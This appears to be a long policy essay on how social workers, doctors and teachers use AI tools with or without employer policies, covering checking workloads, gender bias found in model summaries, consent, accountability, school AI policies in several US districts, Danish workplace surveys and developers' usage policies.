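The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Because caseworkers there used their own judgement and had no algorithm to overrule, the researchers inferred the usual rule from past placements and counted departures from it. After places in transitional housing came free, caseworkers were less likely to refuse one to a household that would normally get it. The odds of a departure were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday.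 Both patterns fit the model, but Lipsky's broader claim that scarcity shapes discretion also predicts the response to free places, and the researchers acknowledge that a weekend backlog could explain the higher odds on Mondays.

In the model, the caseworker can see immediately how much an override would achieve. With an AI draft, finding out whether it needs correcting is often most of the work, so she also has to ration her time for checking.

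### Forty drafts a week

A hypothetical caseworker receives 40 AI drafts a week, four of which (10%) contain a serious error. Carefully checking a draft against her notes and the recording would take 15 minutes and catch 80% of errors. Checking every draft this way would take ten hours a week, but she has only three.

She could instead read every draft quickly. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, and at that rate 40 drafts take three hours. Suppose a quick read catches 30% of serious errors and a glance of under two minutes catches 10%. Suppose also that eight of the 40 drafts are high-stakes documents, such as court reports, with the same error rate as the rest.

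| How she spends three hours | Serious errors left in all 40 drafts | Serious errors left in the eight high-stakes drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful check of 12 drafts chosen at random | 3.04 | 0.61 |
| Quick read of all 40 | 2.80 | 0.56 |
| Careful check of the eight, and a glance at the other 32 | 3.04 | 0.16 |

A professional who reads everything quickly leaves the fewest errors overall, but over 45 working weeks she misses about 25 serious errors in high-stakes documents, compared with about seven if she concentrates on those documents. Concentrating on them does less total harm if an error in a court report is more than 1.6 times as bad as an error elsewhere, which it surely is.

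She also has to decide how to use her checking time before she has seen the whole week's work. On Monday she should save some time for a court report that may arrive on Thursday, and by Friday afternoon she can use whatever remains to check routine notes. *Budgeting Discretion* describes the same moving threshold for a limited supply of overrides rather than minutes.

A more accurate scribe would help her only if her workload stayed the same. If the error rate halved to 5% and her manager doubled her drafts to 80 a week, the drafts would still contain four serious errors a week, and she would have half as much time to check each draft.

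## Equal treatment, consent and responsibility

People rarely know how a professional has used AI in their case. A mother who reads a report about her family can't tell whether the social worker spent two minutes or two hours checking the draft. She may want to know whether another social worker would have treated her family the same way, whether anyone should have asked her permission, and who is responsible for any mistakes.

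### Like cases and different workers

One argument for uniform rules is that people's treatment shouldn't depend on luck. At the university in the United Arab Emirates, a student suspected of using AI might get a second chance or a zero, depending on the lecturer. With a common rule, students would know what to expect and have something to cite in an appeal. A common rule would also leave less room for prejudice. The Boston housing authority stopped staff from choosing applicants' flats for that reason. Without such rules, treatment can also depend on money, since GPs in affluent areas and teachers in well-resourced schools get more help with AI.

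Defenders of discretion reply that people with the same problem on paper often need different things. For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003), Steven Maynard-Moody and Michael Musheno collected stories from police officers, from teachers and from counsellors who help disabled people find work. These workers mostly described themselves as responding to the person in front of them, and less as agents of the state applying its rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* makes the related argument that algorithmic tools can mishandle unusual cases because they rely on statistical patterns.

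But this defence has a weakness, because workers in the stories often stretched the rules for people they considered deserving and were strict with others. Their attention to the individual included a judgement of character that the client had little chance to contest.

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency, gives a more guarded defence in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). He argues that the pressures of the job push workers towards one of three narrow attitudes. Some become indifferent and simply process people, some focus on catching cheats, and others devote themselves to a few clients at the expense of the rest. Zacka thinks an office works best with a mixture of attitudes, because colleagues then challenge one another. A worker who hides her AI use, or asks a chatbot about a difficult case instead of a colleague,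 gets less of that challenge.

These defences cover only some of the differences between workers. A social worker who turns off the AI scribe because a client has paranoia is responding to the client. But when one social worker reads drafts line by line and another skims them, the reason is usually habit or caseload, and neither justifies giving one family a less accurate record than another.

### Many workers using one model

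Treatment might become more uniform if everyone in an office used the same AI model. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares AI systems in public administration to street-level bureaucrats, often indifferent ones, and warns that they can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. In Zacka's terms, the office would lose its mixture of moral outlooks.

Chatbots fit this description less well than automated decision systems, because a worker can ask a chatbot for a warm letter or a stern one. The Victorian court report was too favourable to the parents, so it was hardly indifferent. Workers also use different products and word their requests differently, and a model can give different answers to the same request. Sharing a model therefore makes treatment only somewhat more uniform.

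It can also spread a bias. Suppose social workers decide how many hours of care older people need each week. Their judgements are typically off by 4 hours, too high as often as too low. They then start giving equal weight to their own judgement and to an AI summary that consistently understates women's needs by one hour.

The random error halves to 2 hours, but women now get half an hour too little care a week on average. The typical error for a woman is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1 hours, so most assessments of women are more accurate than before. Yet 1,000 women together lose 500 hours of care a week. A woman who asks for a second opinion may not get the missing time back, because the second social worker uses the same model.

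### Gender differences in AI summaries

The best evidence that a model can have such a bias comes from a London School of Economics (LSE) study, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman used real descriptions of the needs of 617 older people, written by social workers in a London local authority between 2010 and 2020. He made a second version of each with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He left out cases where the change would not make sense, such as a history of mastectomy.

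Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 dated from 2024. Google's T5 and Meta's BART, both from 2019, served as a benchmark.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure, T5 and BART showed some, and Gemma showed the most. The table lists how many times certain words appeared in Gemma's summaries.

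| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| All words about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| All words about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |

The average difference was modest, at about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. The word "disabled" had the most striking ratio but appeared only 19 times in about 7,400 summaries. Some individual pairs differed much more. In one, the man was described as having been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman was described as having "subsequent health complications". In another, an 84-year-old man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent "despite her limitations".

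Councils allocate care according to need, so the gloomier description is more useful to the person described. Rickman did not test whether social workers who read the summaries would offer women less care. He thought meeting the person would correct some of the first impression but probably not all of it.

Checking by professionals is a poor way to catch this bias. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had invented one, so Gemma's summaries of women differed mainly in what they left out. A social worker who checks Mrs Smith's summary may find every sentence true, but she never sees what the model would have written about Mr Smith.

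A council could find the bias by running Rickman's test before it buys a product. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from his results that choosing a model is a clinical decision. The article also says Gemma turned women's physical complaints into emotional ones, but only BART's summaries used the word "emotional" significantly more often for women. When each worker picks her own chatbot, she makes a clinical decision without knowing it, and nobody has tested the chatbot she chose.

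The findings about particular models are dated, because Rickman used small versions from 2024. The descriptions were also no more than 500 words long, and LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) says it is unclear which models councils use. Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other tasks, since Rickman cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia material. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of earlier research, reports gender bias in about 15 of 16 studies that looked for it. Researchers who find bias are probably more likely to publish, but the review suggests a model with no measurable bias was unusual.

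### What people are told

Professional and official bodies differ on whether clients must agree to AI or only know about it. NHS England asks only for openness about AI scribes, whereas the US National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics requires informed consent before a social worker records a client. The code also asks social workers to discuss their technology policies with clients, which would mean that a worker whose employer has no AI policy explains the rules she has made for herself.

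Consent means little if a person cannot safely refuse. A parent under investigation may fear that refusing to be recorded will look like hiding something. For similar reasons, British data protection law discourages public authorities from relying on consent when they handle personal information. In research for Social Work England, social workers thought getting consent to record a meeting was usually fairly simple, but harder when someone was vulnerable or lacked the capacity to decide. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that social workers were also unsure about meaningful consent from children.

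Telling people about AI is easier than getting freely given consent. Dumfries and Galloway Council gives children and families leaflets about its AI scribe, and Stephen Morgan said very few had expressed serious concern. Bruff wanted councils to list their scribes in the government's public register of algorithms in public services. He also wanted decision-makers, such as judges, to be able to identify records that AI had helped to write.

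Neither leaflets nor a register would reveal a tool that the employer doesn't know about. A client can see a phone recording the conversation, but she can't see a caseworker paste notes about her into a chatbot afterwards. In the Victorian case, the family learned about ChatGPT only after a lawyer had spotted it. Workers who hide AI use from colleagues are unlikely to mention it to clients, so clients whose caseworkers use AI without guidance are probably the least likely to hear about it.

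### What carers thought of AI notes

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the experiment that Jed Meers described at the webinar. The 1,102 participants, all carers in England, read about Alex, who has mobility problems and becomes tearful during an hour-long assessment at home. Each was told, at random, that the social worker had typed notes, corrected an AI summary, or used an AI summary without checking it against the recording. They then rated the fairness of the process on nine measures. The table shows the average ratings for five of these measures, on a scale from 1 to 5.

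| Measure | Typed notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Transparency | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Alex's control over the assessment | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Respect for privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |
| Treating Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |

Ratings for typed notes and the checked summary did not differ significantly on six of the nine measures. These included information and transparency, where Meers had told the webinar that the scribe did better. Typed notes scored clearly higher on privacy, treating Alex as a person and collecting only necessary information. The unchecked summary scored significantly lower than both on eight measures.

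The experiment cannot show whether people hold AI to a higher standard, because the social worker in the typed-notes version also reviewed the notes. A fourth version, with typed notes that nobody reviewed, would have shown how much of the drop came from the missing check.

Participants' written comments fell into four broad groups. Enthusiasts welcomed AI, and pragmatists disliked it but thought it inevitable in an overstretched service. Resistant participants thought it did not belong in social care, where tone of voice and emotion matter. Meers told the webinar that most were cautious adopters, who accepted AI on conditions such as consent and a human check. Even the enthusiasts wanted a person to stay involved.

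Many cautious adopters also wanted the person being assessed to see and correct the summary. This could make checking more reliable, because the client was also in the room and may notice if the summary omits something, such as a fall. Client review would work less well in child protection, where a parent may want to remove something true. In that case, the social worker could record the parent's objection beside the original statement.

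These were carers from a paid survey panel, and only 10% had been through a needs assessment themselves, though about half cared for someone who had. The wider public may be less trusting. Nesta, a British innovation charity, commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 adults, and 40% of them trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly.

### Answering to different people

Mark Bovens, who co-wrote the study of the Dutch grants system, later defined accountability as a relationship in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another. The other party can ask questions, pass judgement and possibly impose consequences. A frontline professional has several such relationships, and the lack of an AI policy affects each differently.

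| Who can demand an answer | What the worker or employer answers for | Possible consequences | Effect of having no AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Following instructions and doing the job competently | Discipline or dismissal | The worker has no AI rule to break, but general rules still apply |
| Profession | Meeting the professional code | Restrictions on a licence, or its loss | Little changes |
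| Courts and public regulators | Meeting legal duties, many of which fall on the organisation | Damages, fines or orders | The organisation may struggle to show that it took reasonable steps |
| Client | Explaining decisions and correcting mistakes | A complaint or a loss of trust | The client may never learn that AI played a part |

An employer and a regulator can therefore treat the same mistake differently. An employer with no AI policy may have weak grounds for disciplining a nurse over a chatbot's error in a record, but her regulator can still act against her because she signed the record. The client usually has the least power of the four parties. She can complain or ask to see her file, but neither helps much if she doesn't know that AI wrote part of it.

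### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have helped. News reports concentrated on human error and paid less attention to the design of the control room or to the managers, who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a pipe. The operators did make serious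 mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes much more likely.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

British social workers with AI scribes are in a similar position. A council chooses the scribe, a supplier builds it on another company's model, and the social worker has to catch whatever goes wrong. Parker describes social workers as taking full responsibility for "upstream" risks that they may be unable to assess. *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), a summary of the same Ada Lovelace Institute research carried by Information for Practice, reports that they are accountable despite a lack of training and guidance.

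Employers' priorities can make this worse. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one manager wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker said colleagues talked more about the time the scribe saved than about the quality of its records. If a social worker misses an error because she is rushing to meet a target, the record has her name on it but doesn't mention the target.

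The institute warned that social workers "could face professional or legal repercussions", but the accounts of its research do not describe anyone who had faced them. Many people who took part in the research for Social Work England thought that social workers should answer for the accuracy of their own records, which is reasonable for a conversation they attended. A social worker knows what the client said, so she can fairly answer for a false report of suicidal thoughts, but not for a slight gender bias that shows up only across thousands of summaries.

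The Victorian case is a harder test for Elish's idea that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, because the caseworker had far more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. The caseworker chose ChatGPT, typed in the information and submitted the report, but OVIC found that the department had breached privacy law. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority also acted against an organisation, fining the tax administration €2.75 million over the childcare benefits scandal.

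Both regulators enforce laws that place duties on organisations, so their decisions are weak evidence of what a professional regulator would do. A body that licenses social workers judges individuals, and might have found the Victorian caseworker at fault over the same report. A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely where complaints go mainly to professional regulators or the employer's own disciplinary process.

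Public opinion may also push blame towards frontline staff. *When artificial intelligence meets accountability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey experiment in China on who should answer for public decisions made with AI. Respondents thought it more legitimate to hold the officials who used the system accountable than the developers who built it.

When AI contributes to a mistake, the wrong person may be blamed, or nobody may be. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility dissipates. They argue that these result from how organisations are structured, and that AI does not make them inevitable. A council could avoid one by deciding in advance who is accountable for the choice of an AI scribe, who tests it for bias and who checks each note.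 In the research for Social Work England, it was not always clear whether social workers, their managers or the software's creators were responsible for AI output.

### Whether workers feel accountable

Rules that hold workers responsible for every draft are most effective when workers feel responsible. In *Reduced perceived discretion, diminished felt accountability, and ineffective gender representation*, Xiao (2026) reports an experiment on "felt accountability", which includes how far officials expect to have to account for their actions. The 399 respondents read short descriptions of street-level work with or without AI assistance. AI assistance lowered felt accountability, largely because respondents thought it left them less discretion.

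If real workers react in the same way, social workers may feel less answerable for their notes after a council supplies a scribe and tells them to "own" every note, and some may check the notes less carefully. But the experiment measured reactions to imagined situations, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Four in five GPs who use AI worry about liability, whoever supplied the tool. Doctors may feel more exposed because they could lose their licence.

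The result also may not apply to workers who choose their own tools. Respondents felt less accountable mainly because AI seemed to take decisions away from them, whereas a caseworker who chooses to open a chatbot has made an extra decision. She might feel more responsible for what it writes, or safe because nobody knows she used it.

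## What changes when a policy arrives

Workers may be making their own rules only because chatbots spread faster than employers could write policies. If so, the problem is temporary, but it will end only when employers have policies that change what staff do. *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that 35 American states had official guidance or policies on AI in classrooms by August 2026. Some kinds of policy are much more likely than others to change what staff do.

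### Matland's model

In 1995, the political scientist Richard Matland proposed a way to predict how a policy will turn out in practice. Some researchers started from lawmakers' goals and asked how faithfully officials carried them out. Others, including Lipsky, started from what frontline workers did. Matland argued that each approach suits some policies, depending on how ambiguous a policy's goals or methods are and how much conflict it provokes. Combining high or low ambiguity with high or low conflict gives four types of implementation.

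| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mainly decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Money, staff and other resources |
| Political | Low | High | Who has the power to enforce the policy or resist it |
| Experimental | High | Low | Local conditions and who happens to be involved |
| Symbolic | High | High | Which local coalition is stronger |

A list of approved AI tools belongs in the administrative category if it includes the tools staff want. The instruction is clear and few people object, so the model predicts fairly uniform practice wherever the employer pays for licences and training. But a list is clear only about the products on it. Mills Rodrigo reports that Chicago's school district leaves ChatGPT off its approved list, yet the district's guidebook gives ChatGPT's age restrictions. A teacher could conclude either that ChatGPT is banned or that older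 pupils may use it.

A ban is equally clear, but staff who find AI useful will object to it, which makes its implementation political in Matland's model. The model predicts that a ban will work where managers have the power to enforce it. Matland expected clear policies to be relatively easy to monitor, but a school cannot easily monitor chatbot use on a teacher's own phone.

A vague guideline, such as "use AI responsibly", provokes little conflict because nobody can tell what it forbids. Matland's model predicts that practice will vary between workplaces and that the guideline may become a low priority. If people care strongly about the subject, the guideline becomes symbolic, and the stronger local group decides what it means.

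The model describes policies, so it does not strictly apply where there is none. The closest case it covers is a very ambiguous policy that nobody has yet had a reason to dispute. The model therefore predicts much the same variation with no policy as with a vague guideline, so introducing such a guideline should change little.

Matland also noticed that vagueness helps policies get adopted, because people who disagree can accept the same words and read them differently. A school board that wants to avoid a fight therefore has a reason to choose a vague policy, which is the kind least likely to change what teachers do.

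### Encouragement in Danish workplaces

Large surveys in Denmark provide the best evidence on how AI use varies with employers' policies. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on surveys of workers in 11 occupations, including teachers and office clerks but not doctors, nurses or social workers, in November and December of 2023 and 2024. The comparison of policies comes from the 2024 round, which had about 25,000 responses. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, 21% said their employer allowed it and 6% said their employer prohibited it. Another 13% said there was no policy, and 18% did not know.

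The table shows the estimated share of workers who had ever used a chatbot for work, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and experience.

| What the employer had done | Had used a chatbot for work |
|---|---|
| None of the three measures below | 41% |
| Supplied a chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Encouragement from employers costs almost nothing but made the largest difference of any single measure. It was also associated with a rise in daily use from 7% to 18%, while supplying only a chatbot or only training made a difference of at most two percentage points. Where employers already encouraged AI use, also supplying a chatbot raised the share of workers who had ever used one by only about three points.

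An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), reported that 47% of workers used chatbots when their employers did not encourage it and 83% when they did. The 47% is higher than the 41% in the table because it includes workers whose employers supplied a chatbot or training without encouraging use.

The earlier version reports how often teachers who had used chatbots used them at work, but not how many teachers used them. These teachers used them on 14.0% of workdays if their school encouraged it and 8.8% if it did not, or about three days a month compared with two. They estimated that AI saved them 1.0% of their working hours with encouragement and 0.6% without. Most of this difference came from using AI more often, since the time saved on each day of use was similar (about 24 minutes compared with 21).

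Humlum and Vestergaard call these patterns descriptive, because employers may encourage AI where staff already like it. Firms' age, size, productivity and ownership explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar employers often chose different policies. But these measures would not detect an enthusiastic head teacher who hires enthusiastic staff. Keen users may also be more likely to notice that their employer encourages AI, but the results held when the researchers used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy.

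Gallup found that formal guidance for American teachers encourages AI use more often than informal guidance does. If encouragement raises use, writing more policies would probably increase AI use in schools. The policies would also bring existing use into the open, but teachers would have more output to check.

Chatbot users whose employer provided training but didn't encourage use were about six points less likely to say AI saved them time than users whose employer did neither. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that employers may provide this kind of training to prevent misuse, and trained workers did report more new tasks involving ethics and compliance. Fewer reports of time savings could therefore mean the training worked, if staff now spend that time on checks they used to skip.

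### Whether bans and approved tools reduce unapproved use

Bans seem to reduce AI use. In the 2025 version of the Danish study, workers under a ban were roughly a third as likely as usual to have ever used a chatbot for work. About 1,500 respondents reported a ban, and the comparison includes people who do not use AI. This makes it better evidence than the British GP survey or the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, which both seemed to suggest that bans have little effect.

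A third of the usual rate is still a substantial number of people, but not all of them had broken a ban. Some may have used a chatbot before the ban began or in an earlier job. Other people may have broken the ban without admitting it, so the true rate of violations could be higher or lower.

Bans also seem to affect some workers more than others. Women used chatbots less than men in the same occupation, and about 80% of this gap remained where employers banned chatbots, even though far fewer people there had ever used them. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a Norwegian experiment with hypothetical scenarios, in which a similar gap arose largely because male students would keep using ChatGPT despite a ban. A ban may therefore stop mainly the cautious users, so that those who continue are the most willing to break rules.

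Many employers hope that an approved tool will make unapproved ones unnecessary, but some professionals use AI tools they found themselves even when their employer supplies one. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 17% of GPs used an AI tool from their practice, and about a quarter of these also used one they had found themselves. Among the remaining GPs, about 13% used a tool they had found. The approved tool may not have caused the extra use, because GPs who use one AI tool are probably keener on AI in general. Testing this well would require following the same staff before and after their employer supplied a tool, which the available evidence does not do.

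Danish workers also combine products. In the 2025 version of the study, 39% of daily users of Microsoft Copilot also used ChatGPT, compared with 11% of all workers who used ChatGPT daily. Some employers supply a version of ChatGPT, so not all of this use was unapproved.

The American hospital staff who told Wolters Kluwer that they had no suitable approved tool might switch to a good one if it were available. But those who used unapproved tools to work faster would have little reason to switch to a slower approved tool.

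An employer can also supply a tool without explaining how to use it. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), a survey of 1,000 working Danes, found that almost half had AI tools from their employer, while half had no clear expectations for how to use AI. British councils likewise supplied AI scribes and left social workers to decide how closely to check the drafts.

### Ohio's deadline

Ohio required every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. The Ohio Revised Code's section *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025) required the state's education department to publish a model policy by the end of 2025, and districts could adopt it or write their own. The law also covers charter schools and specialist science and technology schools. At least seven states required district policies by spring 2026, though WHIO's *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools*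 (2026) repeats the common claim that Ohio was first.

In Matland's terms, the law is clear that districts must adopt a policy but vague about what to put in it. A district can meet the deadline by filling in its name on the state's model policy, the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *AI in Education*. The model's stated purposes include preparing students for success, encouraging innovation, making operations more efficient and setting consistent standards for safe use. These goals can conflict when a teacher decides whether to grade essays with a chatbot, and Lipsky thought workers end up settling such conflicts themselves.

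The model predicts that districts will meet the deadline but do different things in classrooms. Early reports fit the second half of this prediction. According to *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?* (Haq, 2026), each district is carrying out the requirement in its own way.

Mad River Local Schools spent about three years on its policy. The district's playbook describes appropriate and inappropriate uses and lists approved tools, and its superintendent told WHIO that the district would keep learning during the year. The draft policy in Columbus, the state's largest district, was more disciplinary towards students. Hoodline's *Columbus classrooms put AI on a short leash* (2026) reports that the draft treated unauthorised AI use as plagiarism, unauthorised collaboration or misrepresentation. This rule works only if someone tells students what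 is authorised, and that will often be their teacher.

Before the deadline, Worthington City Schools adopted a policy that left AI use to teachers' discretion, according to the magazine Government Technology. Teachers there now have official permission, but they still have to decide what to type into a chatbot and how closely to check its answers, much as they would without a policy.

The deadline did force districts to consider the subject. Christopher Lockhart, chief information officer of Columbus City Schools, told Tech & Learning (*Ohio is the first state*) that the state had offered good resources for years but had never told schools, "you have to do something".

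KJK's *Ohio's July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026) argues that adopting the state's model policy will make a district compliant but will not by itself make it safe, and that the gap is widest in special education. KJK is a law firm and may hope to advise worried districts, but its point is sound. The law sets a deadline for adopting a policy, so a district can comply before any teacher has read it.

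State policies can also leave out what teachers find hardest. Chalkbeat's *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own* (2026) reports that states promote AI while teachers have to combat cheating without adequate support. Even among teachers in the Danish survey who had never used a chatbot, 10% said AI had given them new work, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

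### Continuing guidance in Santa Fe

The school board of Santa Fe Public Schools in New Mexico left AI guidance to staff instead of adopting a formal policy, according to Government Technology's *How Santa Fe Schools Are Adopting AI Without Specific Policy*. Katy Grunewald, who coordinates digital learning, writes the guidance and revises it after monthly meetings with teachers. At one meeting, they discussed AI's environmental impact and a study in which students who had used AI on an assignment did worse on memory tests.

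The teachers often disagree at these meetings, which Grunewald considers healthy for such a new technology. They can also discuss habits that staff elsewhere keep from their managers. The meetings come close to providing the mixture of attitudes that Zacka thought an office needed, but only for the teachers who attend.

The guidance is firmer for students than for teachers. Students cannot use ChatGPT. Instead, they have Chat for Schools, a chatbot that the district bought in September 2024 and that logs what they type. Teachers could still use ChatGPT, but Grunewald planned to reconsider this over the summer of 2026.

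The district also supplies Brisk, an AI tool for planning lessons. One teacher, Aaron Girdner, used Brisk alongside other AI tools rather than in place of them, and said the combination had cut the time he needed for a lesson plan from four or five hours to 45 minutes.

Brisk also shows that approving a tool does not settle how teachers should use it. The software recommends uploading students' individualized education programs so that it can tailor its output. Grunewald called uploading these sensitive documents "a high-risk use that we do not encourage". A teacher who follows the approved product's recommendation would therefore go against the district's advice, which is weakly worded.

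Even a formal rule might not make practice uniform. Scott Robbins, another teacher, compared AI with mobile phones, which district policy restricts. One teacher encourages students to use phones for classwork, while the next threatens to confiscate them. Robbins asked what difference a policy makes if so much depends on the class.

Robbins's example suggests that choosing between guidance and policy matters less than applying either one consistently. Staff can correct guidance quickly when a product changes, but it has less authority than a policy. A teacher who ignores guidance has not clearly broken a rule, and one who follows it may have less protection if a parent complains.

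New Mexico left teachers much less choice about a different AI tool, Amira. The state requires pupils from kindergarten to second grade to use it for their reading assessments. Teachers and lawmakers have criticised Amira for struggling with accents and speech differences, though a digital learning coach in the district said her experience had been mostly positive. The requirement is an example of what Matland called political implementation, in which the instruction is clear and the state can enforce it despite objections.

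### New York City's changes of course

In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City's education department blocked it on school networks and devices. Teachers could still use it on phones with mobile data or on their own computers at home, where they do much of their planning. In May, the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the ban and said the initial fear had overlooked the technology's potential.

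Teachers still had no clear rules after the ban ended. The department did not publish a draft policy until March 2026. Mills Rodrigo reports that the draft sorted uses of AI into green, yellow and red categories but largely left students' use to individual teachers. Hundreds of parents testified against it, and city councillors wrote that it did not go far enough. Teachers organised for a moratorium, so at least some did not want the discretion the draft would have given them. The department paused its work on the guidance and had released no new version by the end of August, just before the school year began.

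The draft was vague and contested, which makes it a case of Matland's symbolic type. As the model predicts, the outcome depended on the strength of the groups that opposed it. Meanwhile, teachers in the largest American school district had to start another year without updated rules.

Other districts have introduced new bans. In July 2026, the Katy district near Houston banned generative AI tools for pupils up to sixth grade, and in August the Haddonfield district in New Jersey did the same up to second grade. As Mills Rodrigo describes them, neither ban covers a teacher who plans lessons with a chatbot at home.

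A teacher who learned her employer's rules in 2023 might have to learn different ones in 2026. GPs in England had a similar experience when their regulator changed its mind about which AI scribes were medical devices. The first policy will probably change, and after each change staff have to work out again what is allowed.

### After an organisation adopts a tool

Public bodies can keep an AI tool long after it has failed to meet their expectations. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026) describes a generative AI tool that a Finnish public agency was developing to help claims specialists make decisions. The project continued from one experiment to the next even though the tool did not deliver what its supporters had promised.

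Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept the project going. The most persuasive combination was that the tool would make work more efficient, reduce staff's mental load and treat citizens more fairly. This could appeal to managers, employees and the public, even though the tool still performed poorly. Its supporters also expected better language models to solve its problems, but several times this did not happen.

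As the tool kept failing, attention moved from its output to fixing its users' training, prompts and document formats. Some of this may have been reasonable, since a badly worded request can produce a bad answer. But it also meant that frontline staff had to adapt to a tool that had not yet proved useful to them. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, although here staff took the blame for a project's disappointing results rather than for an accident.

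The Finnish study shows that an employer's approval is weak evidence that a tool works. A claims specialist who distrusts an approved tool may be exercising good judgement, even if her managers think she needs more training. The study covers only one project, so it does not show how often agencies persist with tools that fail.

Employees can also use the same official system in quite different ways. *Automatically Prepared* (Jørring, 2025) draws on 25 interviews and more than 80 hours of observation in Danish employment services, where software automatically generates profiles of clients. The observation makes this stronger evidence of what employees do than interviews alone would be.

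Jørring found that workers coped with the profiles in three ways. In automatic preparation, they simplified how they prepared for a meeting, and in extended preparation they made it more complicated. In what Jørring calls in situ preparation, they spent as little time as possible preparing and searched for information during the meeting, relying on their skill with the computer systems and the rules.

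Workers who took the last approach kept their options open until they had met the client. This adds to the usual account of coping, in which workers either simplify their work or take on more of it. Keeping their options open could help them respond to what the client actually said, but it could also mean they looked at the screen while the client was talking. Jørring concludes that digital projects meant to make public services more efficient often play a different role from the one intended.

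## How far practice is from what developers and lawmakers intend

Developers and lawmakers set conditions on the use of AI in schools, clinics and benefits offices, most commonly that a person must review the output before it affects anyone. Developers write this condition into their usage policies, and the European Union has put a version of it into law. But no developer or lawmaker is present when a teacher decides whether she has read an essay closely enough.

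### What developers' policies require

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions are those that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services, and the sensitive areas include education, medicine and essential government services. The policies do not specify who should do the review or how thorough it must be, but they state that OpenAI's rules do not replace professional duties.

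Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person "meaningfully review" any high-risk recommendation from Claude, with the authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. The user must also tell the person affected that AI played a part. High-risk recommendations include diagnosing a patient, deciding who is eligible for a public benefit and judging whether a student has cheated. Grading counts as high-risk only if the exam or assessment determines admission, graduation, a licence or a certificate.

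The policy exempts internal drafts and summaries that are not the final recommendation. A caseworker could describe almost any draft this way, including a summary of a family's strengths that can shape the recommendation. An agency may also grant a benefit without human review if the decision is wholly favourable to the claimant. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent wrongful refusals, but a wrongful award can also hurt a claimant if the agency later demands the money back.

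In high-risk areas, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids automated decisions that seriously harm individual rights unless a human supervises them. Its examples of these areas include healthcare and social welfare but not education. The list is not exhaustive, so a teacher cannot safely assume that marking is exempt.

The table applies the three policies to four uses.

| Use of the chatbot | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
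|---|---|---|---|
| Marking an ordinary class essay | Human review, if the mark materially affects the pupil | No special requirement | Unclear |
| Marking an essay exam that decides graduation | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure | Unclear |
| Diagnosing a patient | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure | Human supervision, if the decision is automated and could harm the patient's rights |
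| Refusing someone a benefit | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure | Human supervision |

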